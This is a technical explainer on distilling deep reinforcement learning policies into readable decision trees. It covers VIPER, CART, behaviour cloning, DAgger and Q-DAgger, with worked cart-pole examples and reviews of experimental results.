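# Extracting decision-tree policies from deep reinforcement learning agents: VIPER and its successors

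## What it means to copy a neural policy into a decision tree

Decision-tree policy extraction methods turn the behaviour of a trained neural network into if-then rules. The network is trained by deep reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Such networks can play video games and control simulated robots well, but their behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical weights, and nobody can tell what a network will do by reading them. A decision tree expresses a policy as tests on named quantities. If the tree is small, a person can follow it and software can prove properties of it.

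The reference point for this work is VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018). Decision trees are the most common choice of readable substitute for an opaque policy. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Saulières counted 34 works that fit such a substitute, and 17 of them used a decision tree.

### Reinforcement learning in one example

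Cart-pole, a standard test problem, illustrates the basic terms. A pole stands on a cart that slides along a track, and a controller has to keep the pole up by pushing the cart left or right. The *Cart Pole* page of Gymnasium, a library of simulated tasks, documents the usual version. At every step the controller receives the **state**, which consists of four numbers called features: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The two pushes are the **actions**. Each step gives a **reward** of 1. The run ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, when the cart gets more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps (200 in an older version).

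A **policy** is a rule that gives an action for each state. One run of a policy in the environment is a **rollout**, and the total reward of a rollout is its **return**, so a policy that keeps the pole up to the end has a return of 500. The trained network whose policy one wants to copy is the **teacher**, and the tree is the **student**. (Many papers call the teacher the oracle or the expert.)

Two further quantities describe how good a situation is for the teacher. The **Q-value** Q(s, a) is the return to expect from state s onward if the agent takes action a now and the teacher acts from then on. The **state value** V(s) is the return to expect if the teacher acts from s onward, including now. Writing R(s) for the reward in s, P(s′ | s, a) for the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and π*(s) for the teacher's action:

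Q(s, a) = R(s) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summing over next states s′

V(s) = Q(s, π*(s))

Many training algorithms also multiply later rewards by a discount factor slightly below one. Bastani and colleagues leave it out and add up rewards over a fixed number of steps.

Suppose 100 steps have passed, and the pole leans 10 degrees to the right and is falling further. A push to the right brings the cart back under the pole, and the teacher then balances the pole until step 500, so Q(s, right) = 400. After a push to the left, the pole passes 12 degrees within three steps whatever the teacher does, so Q(s, left) = 3. The teacher pushes right, and V(s) = 400. When the pole is upright and still, the teacher can recover from either push, so both Q-values are close to 400. VIPER gives more weight to states like the first, where a wrong action loses much of the future reward.

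A deep Q-network, the design in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), takes the state as input and outputs one Q-value for each action. The agent normally takes the action with the largest Q-value. A policy-gradient network outputs a probability for each action, and the agent chooses its action at random according to those probabilities.

A tree that gives one action per state cannot reproduce a teacher that samples its actions, so the person extracting the tree has to choose a deterministic version of the teacher to copy. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, copies the teacher's most probable action in each state and notes that this deterministic version can receive more or less reward than the original.

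### Decision trees and how CART grows them

A decision tree sorts a state through a series of tests until it arrives at an action. Here is a made-up one for cart-pole, with angles in radians:

```
pole angle <= 0.02?
    yes: pole angular velocity <= 0.30?
        yes: push left
        no:  push right
    no:  push right
```

Each line with a question is an **internal node**, which compares one feature with a fixed number, the **threshold**. Each line that ends in an action is a **leaf**. The **depth** of the tree is the largest number of tests on any path from the top to a leaf, which is two here. Gymnasium's *Basic Usage* guide gives an example starting state with a cart position of about 0.012, a cart velocity of −0.010, a pole angle of 0.023 and an angular velocity of 0.015. The angle is above 0.02, so this tree needs only one test to select the "push right" action.

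When every test has two outcomes, a tree with L leaves has L − 1 internal nodes and 2L − 1 nodes in total. The example has five nodes. Bastani and colleagues found that three nodes (one test and two leaves) were enough for a perfect score of 200 on a version of cart-pole where the cart must also move right. Harder problems need more nodes. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) reports an extracted tree with depth 18, 100 leaves and 199 nodes. A person can still read its first test, which concerns the connection of a particular grid element, but few people could keep the whole tree in mind.

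VIPER fits its trees with CART (Classification and Regression Trees), an algorithm from a 1984 book by Leo Breiman and colleagues. The input is a table of states, each with the action the teacher takes there. CART finds the single test that best separates states with different actions, splits the table in two with it, and repeats the process on each part.

"Best" needs a measure, and the usual one is **Gini impurity**. If a group of states contains action k in proportion pₖ, its impurity is

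H = Σ pₖ (1 − pₖ), summing over actions k

This is 0 when every state in the group has the same action. With two actions it is at most 0.5, when they are equally common. To score a test, CART averages the impurity of the two resulting groups, weighting each group by its size, as scikit-learn's *Decision Trees* guide sets out (scikit-learn is a Python library with a widely used version of CART):

G = (n₁/n) H₁ + (n₂/n) H₂

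Take ten cart-pole states, with the teacher pushing left in five and right in five. The impurity before any split is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. Two of the candidate tests might come out like this:

| Test | States where it holds | States where it fails | G |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pole angle ≤ 0 | 4 left, 0 right (H = 0) | 1 left, 5 right (H = 0.278) | 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.278 = 0.167 |
| Cart position ≤ 0 | 3 left, 2 right (H = 0.48) | 2 left, 3 right (H = 0.48) | 0.5 × 0.48 + 0.5 × 0.48 = 0.48 |

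Pole angle is much the better split, because cart position hardly separates the actions. The four states on the left of the table now all have the same action, so they form a leaf. CART can keep splitting the other six until each group has a single action, or until it reaches a size limit or has too few states left to split. If it stops here, the second leaf takes the majority action, "push right", and the tree chooses a different action from the teacher in one state out of ten. Gini impurity gives that error the same weight whether it is harmless or makes the pole fall.

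CART is greedy, meaning that it picks the best test available at each step and never revises it. It can therefore miss a better overall tree that starts with a worse test. Finding the best tree is NP-complete under several definitions of "best", so exact search quickly requires too much computation in practice, and most software uses the greedy method instead.

### The task, and two uses for the result

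Given a teacher and a simulator, the task is to find a tree within a size limit that earns a return similar to the teacher's. Let J(π) be the expected return of a policy π, and let Π be the set of trees within the limit. The goal is to find the tree in Π with the largest J(π), using the teacher's actions and Q-values to help with the search. The simulator matters because a tree's actions determine which states it meets next, and a fixed table of the teacher's decisions doesn't record what happens after the tree acts differently from the teacher.

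The size limit matters just as much. For half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree with a return of 4,014, against 4,189 for the network, but the tree has 9,757 nodes, too many for a person to read.

Why involve a network at all, when one could train a tree on the reward directly? Bastani and colleagues tried this on cart-pole with fitted Q iteration, an older method that they set up to refit a tree policy at every step. After 200,000 rollouts its return was 104.3 out of 200. They draw on an explanation from earlier work on compressing networks: networks do better mainly because they are easier to train, and much less because they can represent more. If that is right, good trees may exist that direct training fails to find, and imitation is another way to look for them. (This was one baseline on one problem, so it is weak evidence about direct training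 in general.)

People want extracted trees for two different purposes, and a tree can be good for one and bad for the other.

When a tree replaces the network, it should be judged by the return it gets in its own rollouts and by any safety property the operator cares about. Agreement with the network has no value in itself. Garrido-Merchán extracted a policy as a program in the logic language Prolog, then edited it, keeping only the edits that raised its return. On a small key-and-door task with a teacher whose training he had cut short, the edited program got a higher return than the teacher in all fifteen runs. This makes it a good replacement, but each edit that overrides the teacher also makes the program a less accurate description of the teacher's policy.

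Return can also leave out things an operator would care about. Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, extracted a pole-balancing tree that matched its teacher's full return. The network applied smoothly varying force, while the tree kept switching direction at high frequency. The simulated reward did not penalise this switching, which would cause wear on real hardware.

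When the tree serves as a description, the network keeps acting, and people read the tree to learn what the network does. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), for example, extracts a tree from an agent and bases its explanations of the agent's behaviour on that tree. The central measure for a descriptive tree is **fidelity**, the share of states in which the tree and the network choose the same action. The term goes back at least to the mid-1990s, when Craven and Shavlik distinguished it from accuracy in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. Their tree for a heart-disease dataset gave the correct diagnosis on 81.8% of test cases and the same diagnosis as the network on 94.1%.

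In reinforcement learning, a fidelity figure means little without knowing whether it was measured on the states the tree visits or the states the network visits, because these may differ. When the tree serves as a description of the network, the network's states are the relevant ones, since the network will be running. People must also be able to use the description, which can be tested directly. Qian and Zhao (2025), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, gave participants game states and the extracted policy and had them work out by hand which action the agent would take.

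A student that imitates the original policy with higher fidelity does not always earn a higher return. *ORCAID* (2026), which fits rules to policies with continuous actions, attributes the mismatch to small deviations that compound over time and lead the student onto a different path.

A tree that earns a perfect return can still be an unreliable description of the network. Bastani and colleagues extracted a 31-node tree for a simplified game of Pong, and both the tree and the network got the maximum score of 250, averaged over 50 rollouts. An automated solver then found a case near the edge of the screen where the tree's paddle oscillates and may miss the ball, a fault the network did not have. Adding one test at the top of the tree fixed the problem, and the solver proved that the repaired tree never loses. The repaired tree could therefore replace the network, but the original would have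 misled anyone using it to understand how the network plays near the edge of the screen. The proof for the repaired tree also does not apply to the network.

### Where the method came from

Craven and Shavlik's algorithm, TREPAN, already copied a trained classifier into a decision tree. It used the classifier to label as many new inputs as it needed, grew a tree from the labels, and accepted a limit on the number of internal nodes (15 in their experiments) to keep the tree readable. But TREPAN did not have to deal with rollouts, because a classifier's output for one input does not affect which input comes next.

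Training a small model on a large model's outputs spread for a more practical reason, which was to save memory and computation. Bucila, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006), in *Model Compression*, compressed large collections of models into smaller, faster models, usually with little loss in performance. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, developed the approach further, and "distillation" became a common name for it.

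The method for handling rollouts came from imitation learning, in which a program learns a task from an expert's choices. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010, published at a conference in 2011), Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation), in which the learner acts and the expert labels the states that the learner reaches. They tested it on a car-racing game with a human expert and on Super Mario Bros. with a planning program as the expert. A neural network works well as the expert because it can label any number of states with very little computation.

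VIPER, short for "Verifiability via Iterative Policy ExtRaction", combines these lines of work and weights each state by how much reward a wrong action there could lose. According to the VIPER paper, earlier work extracted trees to make policies interpretable, while VIPER's purpose was to make it possible to prove statements about a policy over whole regions of states. Such proofs are much easier for a tree than for a network. For each of five states in Atari Pong, it took under three seconds to compute how far the inputs can shift before the tree's action changes. For a network with the same inputs, the verification tool Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and had no answer after an hour on the fifth.

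### The loop

VIPER's procedure has five steps:

1. Run a policy in the simulator and record the states it reaches. In the first round this policy is the teacher, and in every later round it is the latest tree.
2. Label each of those states with the teacher's action, and add them to the data from all earlier rounds.
3. Draw a new sample from the data, in which states turn up more often the more a wrong action there would cost.
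4. Fit a tree to the sample with CART, within the size limit.
5. Go back to step 1 with the new tree. After a set number of rounds (80 for Atari Pong, with ten rollouts in each), compare all the trees in validation and keep the best, which need not be the last.

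## Collecting states and labelling them with the teacher's actions

The simplest way to get training data is to let the teacher act and record each state with the action the teacher took. Fitting the tree once to these records is called **behaviour cloning**. The resulting tree often agrees with the teacher on nearly every recorded state but can still fail badly when it acts.

Suppose a cart-pole teacher always keeps the cart within 0.3 units of the centre. The cart's position hardly varies in the data, so CART does not split on it, and the tree chooses its pushes from the pole's angle and speed alone. Suppose also that a slightly wrong threshold makes the tree push right a little too often. The cart drifts, and after 150 steps it is 1.5 units from the centre. The teacher would act to bring it back, but the data contain no such state, so the tree acts as it would in the middle of the track.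 The run ends when the cart passes 2.4 units.

### How small errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that errors of this kind compound, with a bound on the loss that grows with the square of the task's length. Ross and colleagues state the bound in terms of costs. Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, a rollout has T steps, and the student chooses a different action from the teacher in a share ε of the states that the teacher visits. Then

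student's expected cost ≤ teacher's expected cost + T²ε

With T = 20 and an error rate of 1%, the extra cost can be as high as 20 × 20 × 0.01 = 4, out of a possible 20.

The square arises because a longer rollout has more steps at which the student can go wrong and more steps that a mistake can affect afterwards. In the worst case, the student never recovers from its first wrong action and incurs the full loss of 1 at that step and every later one. The chance that it has gone wrong by step t is 1 − 0.99ᵗ, and adding this up over 20 steps gives an expected loss of about 2. The table compares this with a forgiving task, where each mistake affects only the step at which it occurs.

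| Steps per rollout (T) | Bound, T²ε | Expected loss if the student never recovers | Expected loss if each mistake costs one step, Tε |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 4 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 40 | 16 | 7.2 | 0.4 |
| 200 | 400 | 114 | 2 |

At 200 steps, the bound exceeds the largest possible cost, so it doesn't limit the student's cost. But a student that chooses the teacher's action 99% of the time in states the teacher visits can still incur more than half of that maximum.

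Most tasks lie somewhere between the last two columns. Ross and colleagues point to problems where the loss does grow quadratically, so nobody can improve the bound without further assumptions. It is less clear how well the bound describes imitation learning in general. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) re-examine what they call the apparent gap between cloning and methods that query the teacher during training in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*. Small trees have a particular difficulty here because they usually keep some error however much data they get.

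Compounding errors show up as high fidelity on the teacher's states but a low return in the tree's own rollouts. If fidelity on the teacher's states is also low, the tree is probably too small or lacks a feature it needs, and collecting states from different rollouts will not fix that alone.

### DAgger, round by round

From the second round on, DAgger deals with compounding errors by collecting new data from the latest tree's own rollouts. **Relabelling** means recording the teacher's action, instead of the tree's, for a state that the tree reached.

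In the cart-pole example, round two adds rollouts in which the cart drifts to the right. The rows with the cart 1.5 units from the centre are now labelled with the teacher's corrections. These differ from its pushes near the centre, so a test on cart position lowers the Gini impurity, and CART is more likely to include one. If the new tree overcorrects and the cart drifts to the left, round three adds those states too, so nobody has to predict the tree's mistakes in advance.

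The teacher and the tree can take different inputs. In Bastani and colleagues' Atari Pong experiment, the teacher network takes images and the tree takes seven numbers, such as the ball's position and velocity. The simulator then has to supply both versions of each state, one for the tree to act on and one for the teacher to label.

Ross and colleagues also proved a bound for DAgger. Let u be the most extra cost that one wrong action can cause if the teacher takes over straight afterwards. Let ε_N be the lowest average error that any single policy of the permitted kind could achieve on the states from all N rounds. After enough rounds, at least one of the students satisfies

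student's expected cost ≤ teacher's expected cost + uTε_N + a constant

where the constant does not grow with T. If the teacher can recover from any mistake within a few steps, u is small. With u = 1, T = 20 and ε_N = 1%, the middle term is 0.2, compared with 4 for behaviour cloning. If a single mistake can ruin the rest of the rollout whoever takes over, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears.

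The comparison makes DAgger look slightly better than it is when the student is a small tree. The error rate ε is measured on the teacher's states, but ε_N is measured on the more varied states that a series of imperfect students reached, where a tree with few leaves may well make more errors. The proof also assumes a convex loss, roughly one with no false minima where a learner can get stuck. Bastani and colleagues point out that decision trees do not have such a loss, so refitting with CART in every round is a heuristic without DAgger's guarantee.

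### Experiments on cloning and DAgger

*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest comparison, covering about 40,000 policies extracted from networks that other people had already trained. The extraction program performs behaviour cloning when run for one round and DAgger when run for several. It performs Q-DAgger if it also weights each state by its Q-gap, the value lost by taking the worst possible action there. The total number of states was 50,000 or 100,000 regardless of the number of rounds, so DAgger did not get more data than behaviour cloning.

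The 15 types of student were linear policies, ordinary trees in five sizes, oblique trees in five sizes, and small neural networks in four sizes. Kohler and colleagues averaged each student's return over 100 rollouts and placed it on a scale from a random agent's return to the teacher's.

| Tasks | Policies | Methods compared | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 classic control tasks, such as cart-pole | about 35,000 | Cloning, DAgger, Q-DAgger | DAgger beat cloning; students almost always matched the teacher |
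| 4 robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo | about 5,000 | Cloning, DAgger | DAgger beat cloning; students fell short of the teacher on average |
| 4 Atari games, with states that list objects | about 400 | DAgger, Q-DAgger | Q-DAgger did best; students fell short of the teacher on average |

This is good evidence that training on states the student visits helps on control tasks. Kohler and colleagues did not run cloning on Atari, and they could not run Q-DAgger on MuJoCo because the teachers' actions there are continuous, so the results don't cover either case. The averages also pool all 15 types of student, so they do not isolate the effect on trees. The program returns the student from the last round even if an earlier one was better, which may have put DAgger at a disadvantage.

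Engelhardt, Meinen and colleagues (2024), in *Putting the Iterative Training of Decision Trees to the Test*, tried the same kind of loop on a physical machine. Their earlier work in simulation had used oblique trees, whose tests combine several features. On standard control tasks, these trees got returns at least as high as their teachers' and, in most cases, higher.

In the physical task, a cart on a 1.5-metre track swings a hanging metal rod, almost a metre long, upright and then balances it. Every tenth of a second, the controller moves the cart left, moves it right or leaves it alone, for up to 1,000 steps. The teacher was a deep Q-network with an average return of 7,139 ± 1,517 over 100 rollouts. Engelhardt and colleagues grew ten trees in each round because trees grown from the same data differed a lot in quality. They ran each tree five times and relabelled the states the best one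 had reached.

The trees from the initial round, which amounts to behaviour cloning, rarely got the rod upright. Returns began to rise after the fourth round of relabelling, and the best tree came from the seventh, with an average return of 7,595 (plus or minus 827). Performance then fell again, possibly because of overfitting. The best tree's average comes from only five rollouts, and the tree was chosen for doing well in those same rollouts, so the result supports the claim that it matched its teacher but not that it was better. The tree had 599 internal nodes and 600 leaves. The team merged neighbouring leaves with the same action, which reduced it to 497 internal nodes and 498 leaves without changing its behaviour.

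### Who acts, how many rounds, and what to keep

DAgger can transfer control from the teacher to the student gradually. In its general form, the teacher makes a certain fraction of the decisions in each round, such as all of them in round one, half in round two and a quarter in round three, and the student makes the rest. The teacher keeps some control in the early rounds because the first few trees make many mistakes and reach states that later, better trees never reach. Ross and colleagues nevertheless found that the simplest schedule, which gives the student full control from round two, often performed best.

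Theory is little help in choosing the number of rounds. With a fixed number of rollouts per round, one of Ross and colleagues' guarantees requires a number of rounds that grows with T², where T is the number of steps in the task. For a 200-step task, that is on the order of 40,000 rounds, and nobody runs that many. Engelhardt and colleagues used ten, and VIPER used 80 for Atari Pong. On a real robot, the number of rounds is limited by time, since one round of fifty rollouts takes up to 2.6 hours when each rollout lasts up to 100 seconds and is followed by a 90-second pause for the rod to come to rest.

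When the total number of states is fixed, more rounds mean fewer states from each tree. With 100,000 cart-pole states, ten rounds allow at least 20 rollouts per tree, but 100 rounds may allow only two, which might not be enough to show how a tree fails. It makes sense to plot the return of each round's tree and stop when the return levels off, keeping all the trees in case a later one is worse.

Discarding the rows from earlier rounds would make the table follow the current tree more closely, but it would also remove the examples that had corrected earlier mistakes, and the next tree might repeat them. If the first round is large, however, keeping every row leaves the trees' own states as a small share of the table. Engelhardt and colleagues started with 32,200 states from the teacher's rollouts and added at most 1,750 per round, so by the seventh round the trees' own states made up at most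 28% of the table. They name this ratio as a weakness of their experiment. In VIPER's Pong setup, all rounds are the same size, so the teacher's rollouts end up supplying only one in 80 rows.

Dropping part of each rollout can also help. The robot's teacher first got the rod upright after a median of 151 steps, so most of a 1,000-step rollout shows it balancing. Trees fitted to whole rollouts failed to swing the rod up. Engelhardt and colleagues therefore kept only the first 350 steps of each rollout, a cut-off they chose after extensive preliminary tests. If a tree handles the common part of a task well but always fails at a short, essential part, its training data is probably imbalanced in the same way.

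### Which action to record

When the teacher outputs probabilities, one can record its most probable action (a greedy label) or draw an action at random according to the probabilities (a sampled label). Suppose that in some region of the state space the teacher pushes right with probability 0.6 and left otherwise. Out of 100 sampled labels there, about 60 will be "right" and 40 "left". The Gini impurity is 0.48, and no test can reliably separate the two groups because they differ only by chance. CART may still use up nodes on meaningless splits. With greedy labels, all 100 rows are labelled "right" and one leaf is enough.

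Greedy labels are therefore the better default for a tree with a size limit, although the tree then copies a deterministic version of the teacher. Sampling can still help in the teacher's first-round rollouts, because a teacher that sometimes takes its second choice reaches more varied states. Those states can still be given greedy labels afterwards.

A third option is to record the teacher's Q-values. Li, Lan and Papka (2024), in *Interpretable Modeling of Deep Reinforcement Learning Driven Scheduling*, did this for a deep Q-network that schedules jobs on a supercomputer. The network gives each waiting job a Q-value based on the job's size, its estimated length and how busy the machine is, and the scheduler runs the job with the highest value next. The student is a regression tree, which predicts a number rather than a category. A small error in a predicted Q-value can change which job has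 the highest value, so that the tree chooses differently from the teacher and soon reaches states that are missing from its data. A tree fitted once did not match the network closely, so Li and colleagues added five rounds of DAgger.

### Keeping only states where the choice matters

The scheduling trees were still very large, so Li and colleagues shrank them by fitting each tree only to states with more than three jobs waiting, a cutoff they set by hand. They call these critical states. When few jobs are waiting, the scheduler has little to choose between, and any job it passes over will probably start soon anyway.

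They tested the rule on job records from two machines at the San Diego Supercomputer Center, using 10,000 jobs for training and 2,500 others for testing. Compared with DAgger on all states, the rule made the trees up to 34% smaller on one machine and up to 48% smaller on the other, which was less busy and so had more states to discard. With trees of depth 10 or 12, average waiting time and slowdown (a job's total time divided by its running time) rose by at most 1% on the busier machine and 2% on the other. Compared with the network, they rose by at most 3% and 5%.

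The rule needs no Q-values, but someone must know the task well enough to say where choices matter. It is also crude, because a state with four waiting jobs counts as much as one with 20, and a state with two does not count at all, even if one of those jobs would occupy the whole machine for a day. VIPER applies the same idea with graded weights.

Li and colleagues also used a tree to find a fault in a teacher. They trained one network with a plausible reward that included the time jobs had already waited. The extracted tree based its decisions mainly on waiting time, and further analysis showed that it favoured the jobs that had waited longest, much like a first-come, first-served queue. But the goal was to minimise average slowdown, which calls for running short jobs early. A network trained with a better reward cut average waiting time and slowdown by up to 66%, and its tree based its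 decisions mainly on job length.

### Adding states that no policy visited

Relabelling works for any state the teacher can take as input, including states that no rollout has reached. *ORCAID* uses this to add variety to the data before the student acts. It runs the teacher and groups similar visited states into clusters. It then picks cluster centres at random with equal probability, adds random noise to their continuous features, and records the teacher's action at each resulting point. Sampling clusters equally prevents regions that the teacher visits constantly, such as the area around the starting state, from dominating the data. The noise adds states near the teacher's path, where a slightly inaccurate student is likely to end up.

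The noise has a standard deviation of 0.15 on features scaled from 0 to 1. If cart-pole's pole angle were scaled over the 24-degree range in which a run continues, that would be 3.6 degrees. Sampling the whole state space at random would be simpler, but the number of points needed grows too fast with the number of features. Noise can produce combinations of features that never occur in the real system, and the tree may use some of its nodes to handle them.

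ORCAID then runs DAgger with a filter. In each later round, the student acts and the teacher relabels, but ORCAID adds only states where the two actions differ significantly, after another round of clustering and resampling. This keeps the dataset small and focused on the student's errors. The data no longer reflect how often any policy visits each state, so agreement on the training data is weak evidence of fidelity in rollouts.

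SILVER with RL-guided labeling, the method of Qian and Zhao, uses far fewer states. For each state in 1,000 of the teacher's rollouts, it computes Shapley values, which measure how much each feature contributes to the network's output. It groups the states by these values into as many clusters as there are actions. For each pair of clusters, it finds the state closest to halfway between them, on the assumption that the teacher's choice changes near there, and labels that state with the teacher's action. An earlier version of SILVER inferred the action from the clusters alone, which is reasonable with two actions but less so with many, because a state can then lie close to several clusters at once.

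Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions and 36 pairs of clusters, so the tree learns from 36 labelled states. Road Runner has 18 actions and 153 pairs. A tree trained on so few states is easy to read, but the results do not show that it describes the network well. On Road Runner, the tree extracted from a deep Q-network got a slightly higher return than the network but chose the same action in only 54.7% of states. Qian and Zhao's definition of this measure, fidelity, does not specify which policy's states to use. On Ms. Pac-Man, a logistic regression had a fidelity of 82.9% but a low return. With about four labelled states per action in Ms. Pac-Man, a tree can easily miss much of what the network normally does.

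### Varying the scenarios

All the states may come from one version of the environment, and a tree that works there may fail in a slightly different one. Roth, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *MSVIPER*, extracted trees for robot navigation from rollouts in several scenarios, such as rooms with static obstacles and rooms with moving ones. They had trained the teacher on a series of increasingly difficult scenarios, and they pooled the data from all scenarios for the tree. They compared the result with VIPER trees from a single scenario:

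| Task | Policy | Reward per step | Nodes | Depth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Avoiding obstacles | Network | 0.29 | – | – |
| | Tree, one scenario | 0.23 | 2,651 | 25 |
| | Tree, several scenarios | 0.30 | 411 | 16 |
| Finding and following a person | Network | 0.464 | – | – |
| | Tree, one scenario | 0.097 | 2,073 | 22 |
| | Tree, several scenarios | 0.19 | 1,681 | 20 |

More varied data led to smaller trees, which is a little surprising because more situations might seem to require more tests. Roth and colleagues attribute this to better coverage of critical states and less overfitting. The benefit was limited on the second task, where the better tree still gets only about 40% of the network's reward.

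In MSVIPER's published pseudocode, the teacher acts in every round. If the experiments followed it, the improvement came from the variety of scenarios, not from states the student visited, and the two methods could be combined.

The data also affected how much repair the trees needed. Some trees made the robot turn left and right repeatedly, and Roth and colleagues corrected this by editing nodes, without retraining. The tree trained on data from several scenarios needed changes to 11 of its 1,429 nodes, which cut the measured oscillation from 96% to 6%. The tree trained on data from one scenario needed changes to 31.

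Collecting states from new scenarios helps only if the teacher acts well in them. *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (2021) tested VIPER trees on larger grids than those used in training. The trees did not transfer, even though their features did not depend on grid size. One suggested cause is that the teacher had trained only on small grids. Labelling states from large grids would not solve this, because the labels would come from the same teacher. The other suggested cause is that a tree gives one action per state and cannot represent certain looping behaviours.

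### States the teacher never meets

If the tree is supposed to describe the network, training it on the student's states can be seriously misleading. In the cart-pole example, the teacher never lets the cart drift 1.5 units from the centre. After a few rounds of DAgger, though, such states may make up much of the table, and the tree's first test may be about the cart's position. A reader would conclude that position strongly affects the network's choices, although that test almost never makes a difference in the network's own rollouts. Under a tight size limit, handling drift also uses up leaves that could cover situations the network actually meets. *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (2021) makes a related criticism, that aggregating data distorts the model, and fits its trees offline instead.

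The teacher's labels may be worse in these states. A network that has learned to keep the cart centred may have had little recent training at the edge of the track, so its actions there may be poor examples to copy.

Which states to collect depends on what the tree is for. A tree that will replace the network needs data from the states it reaches itself, and the experiments on control tasks support including them. When the tree only describes the network, the network chooses every action, so the tree's errors cannot compound. Behaviour cloning is then a reasonable choice, because it fits the tree to the states the teacher visits, which are the ones where fidelity matters. But if people want to know how the network would respond to a disturbance, such as a push to the cart, the data should also include states away from the network's usual path, ideally ones that such a disturbance would produce.

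If one tree has to serve both purposes, it helps to record which policy was acting when each state was visited. One can then measure fidelity separately on the teacher's states and on the student's, and refit the tree with more weight on either.

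## Weighting states by the cost of a mistake

A tree with a size limit will usually get some of the collected states wrong, and plain DAgger counts all of these errors equally. Ross and Bagnell's *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (2014) describes how this can fail when a program learns to drive near a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert steers straight ahead, which is easy to imitate. A student that drives off the cliff immediately may therefore have a lower error rate than one that stays on the road and sometimes steers a little differently from the expert.

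Q-DAgger keeps DAgger's rounds of rollouts and relabelling, but weights each error by how much reward a wrong action in that state could lose.

### The loss from one action

If the student π takes action π(s) in state s, its loss there is

ℓ(s, π) = V(s) − Q(s, π(s))

Both values assume that the teacher makes all later decisions, so the difference is the loss from this decision alone. In the earlier cart-pole example, where the pole is falling to the right, V(s) = 400 and Q(s, left) = 3. A student that pushes left has a loss of 397, and one that pushes right has a loss of 0.

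The loss is zero when the student and teacher agree. It can be negative, because an imperfect teacher sometimes chooses a worse action than the student does.

### Why the losses add up to the lost return

This definition assumes that the teacher takes over after one action, but in a real rollout the student keeps acting. Bastani and colleagues prove in Lemma 2.1 that the losses still add up to exactly the teacher's return minus the student's.

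Let the student act for T steps, passing through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and let aₜ be its action at step t. Less reward remains later in a run, so the values depend on the step, and we write Vₜ and Qₜ. By the definition of a Q-value,

Qₜ(sₜ, aₜ) = R(sₜ) + the expected value of Vₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁)

On average, then, the loss at step t is Vₜ(sₜ) − R(sₜ) − Vₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁). For a three-step task the losses are

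```
step 0:   V₀(s₀) − R(s₀) − V₁(s₁)
step 1:   V₁(s₁) − R(s₁) − V₂(s₂)
step 2:   V₂(s₂) − R(s₂) − V₃(s₃)
```

When we add the lines, V₁ and V₂ cancel, because each appears once with a plus and once with a minus. V₃ is zero because the run is over. What remains is V₀(s₀), the teacher's expected return from the start, minus the rewards that the student collected. The same cancellation works for any T, so

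expected sum of the student's losses = J(π*) − J(π)

where J is the expected return, as before. (Bastani and colleagues use J for expected cost, so their two terms are the other way round. Their appendix also has T⁻¹ℓ in the proof where it should have Tℓ.)

In the cart-pole example, suppose the student goes 100 steps without a mistake that lowers its total reward, then pushes left as the pole falls to the right. It collects a reward of 100 + 3 = 103, and the teacher would have collected 500. The difference of 397 is the loss from that single push.

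The sum has to run over the states that the student visits, which is another reason to collect the student's own rollouts. Garrido-Merchán credits the general result, the performance-difference lemma, to a 2002 paper by Kakade and Langford, but swaps the roles, summing over the teacher's states with Q-values that assume the student acts afterwards. Q-DAgger's version is more convenient for repeated fitting because the teacher's Q-values stay the same in every round, while the student's would need a new estimate for each new tree.

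Garrido-Merchán's experiments also suggest how much it matters to count costs instead of errors. His key-and-door task has 16,944 reachable states, few enough to compute every quantity exactly. A bound that assigned the largest possible cost to each disagreement was too loose to be informative. Using the actual cost of each disagreement made the bound informative in all fifteen runs and tighter by a median factor of about 13,700, so most disagreements must have cost a tiny fraction of the worst case.

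### From the exact loss to the Q-gap

The exact loss is awkward to minimise because it depends on which wrong action the student takes. Q-DAgger replaces it with a simpler quantity that is never smaller. Let g(s, π) be 1 if the student's action differs from the teacher's and 0 if it is the same. Then

V(s) − Q(s, π(s)) ≤ [V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)] × g(s, π)

If the two agree, both sides are zero. If they disagree, g is 1, and the inequality holds because no action has a Q-value below the minimum. The part in square brackets, the Q-gap, does not depend on the student, so each row of the table needs only one fixed weight. Fitting the student then becomes ordinary classification in which some rows count for more.

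The theory also requires a convex function. The function g jumps from 0 to 1, so it is not convex, and Bastani and colleagues replace it with a convex upper bound, such as the hinge loss. For a classifier that outputs a score, positive when it chooses the teacher's action, the hinge loss is 1 minus the score, or 0 if the score is above 1. A wrong choice has a negative score, so its hinge loss is above 1.

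With two actions, the Q-gap equals the value lost by a mistake, provided the teacher takes the better action. With three or more, it can be much larger than the loss. Suppose the Q-values are 10, 9.9 and 0, and the teacher takes the first action. A student that takes the second loses 0.1, but the Q-gap is 10, which is the loss from taking the third.

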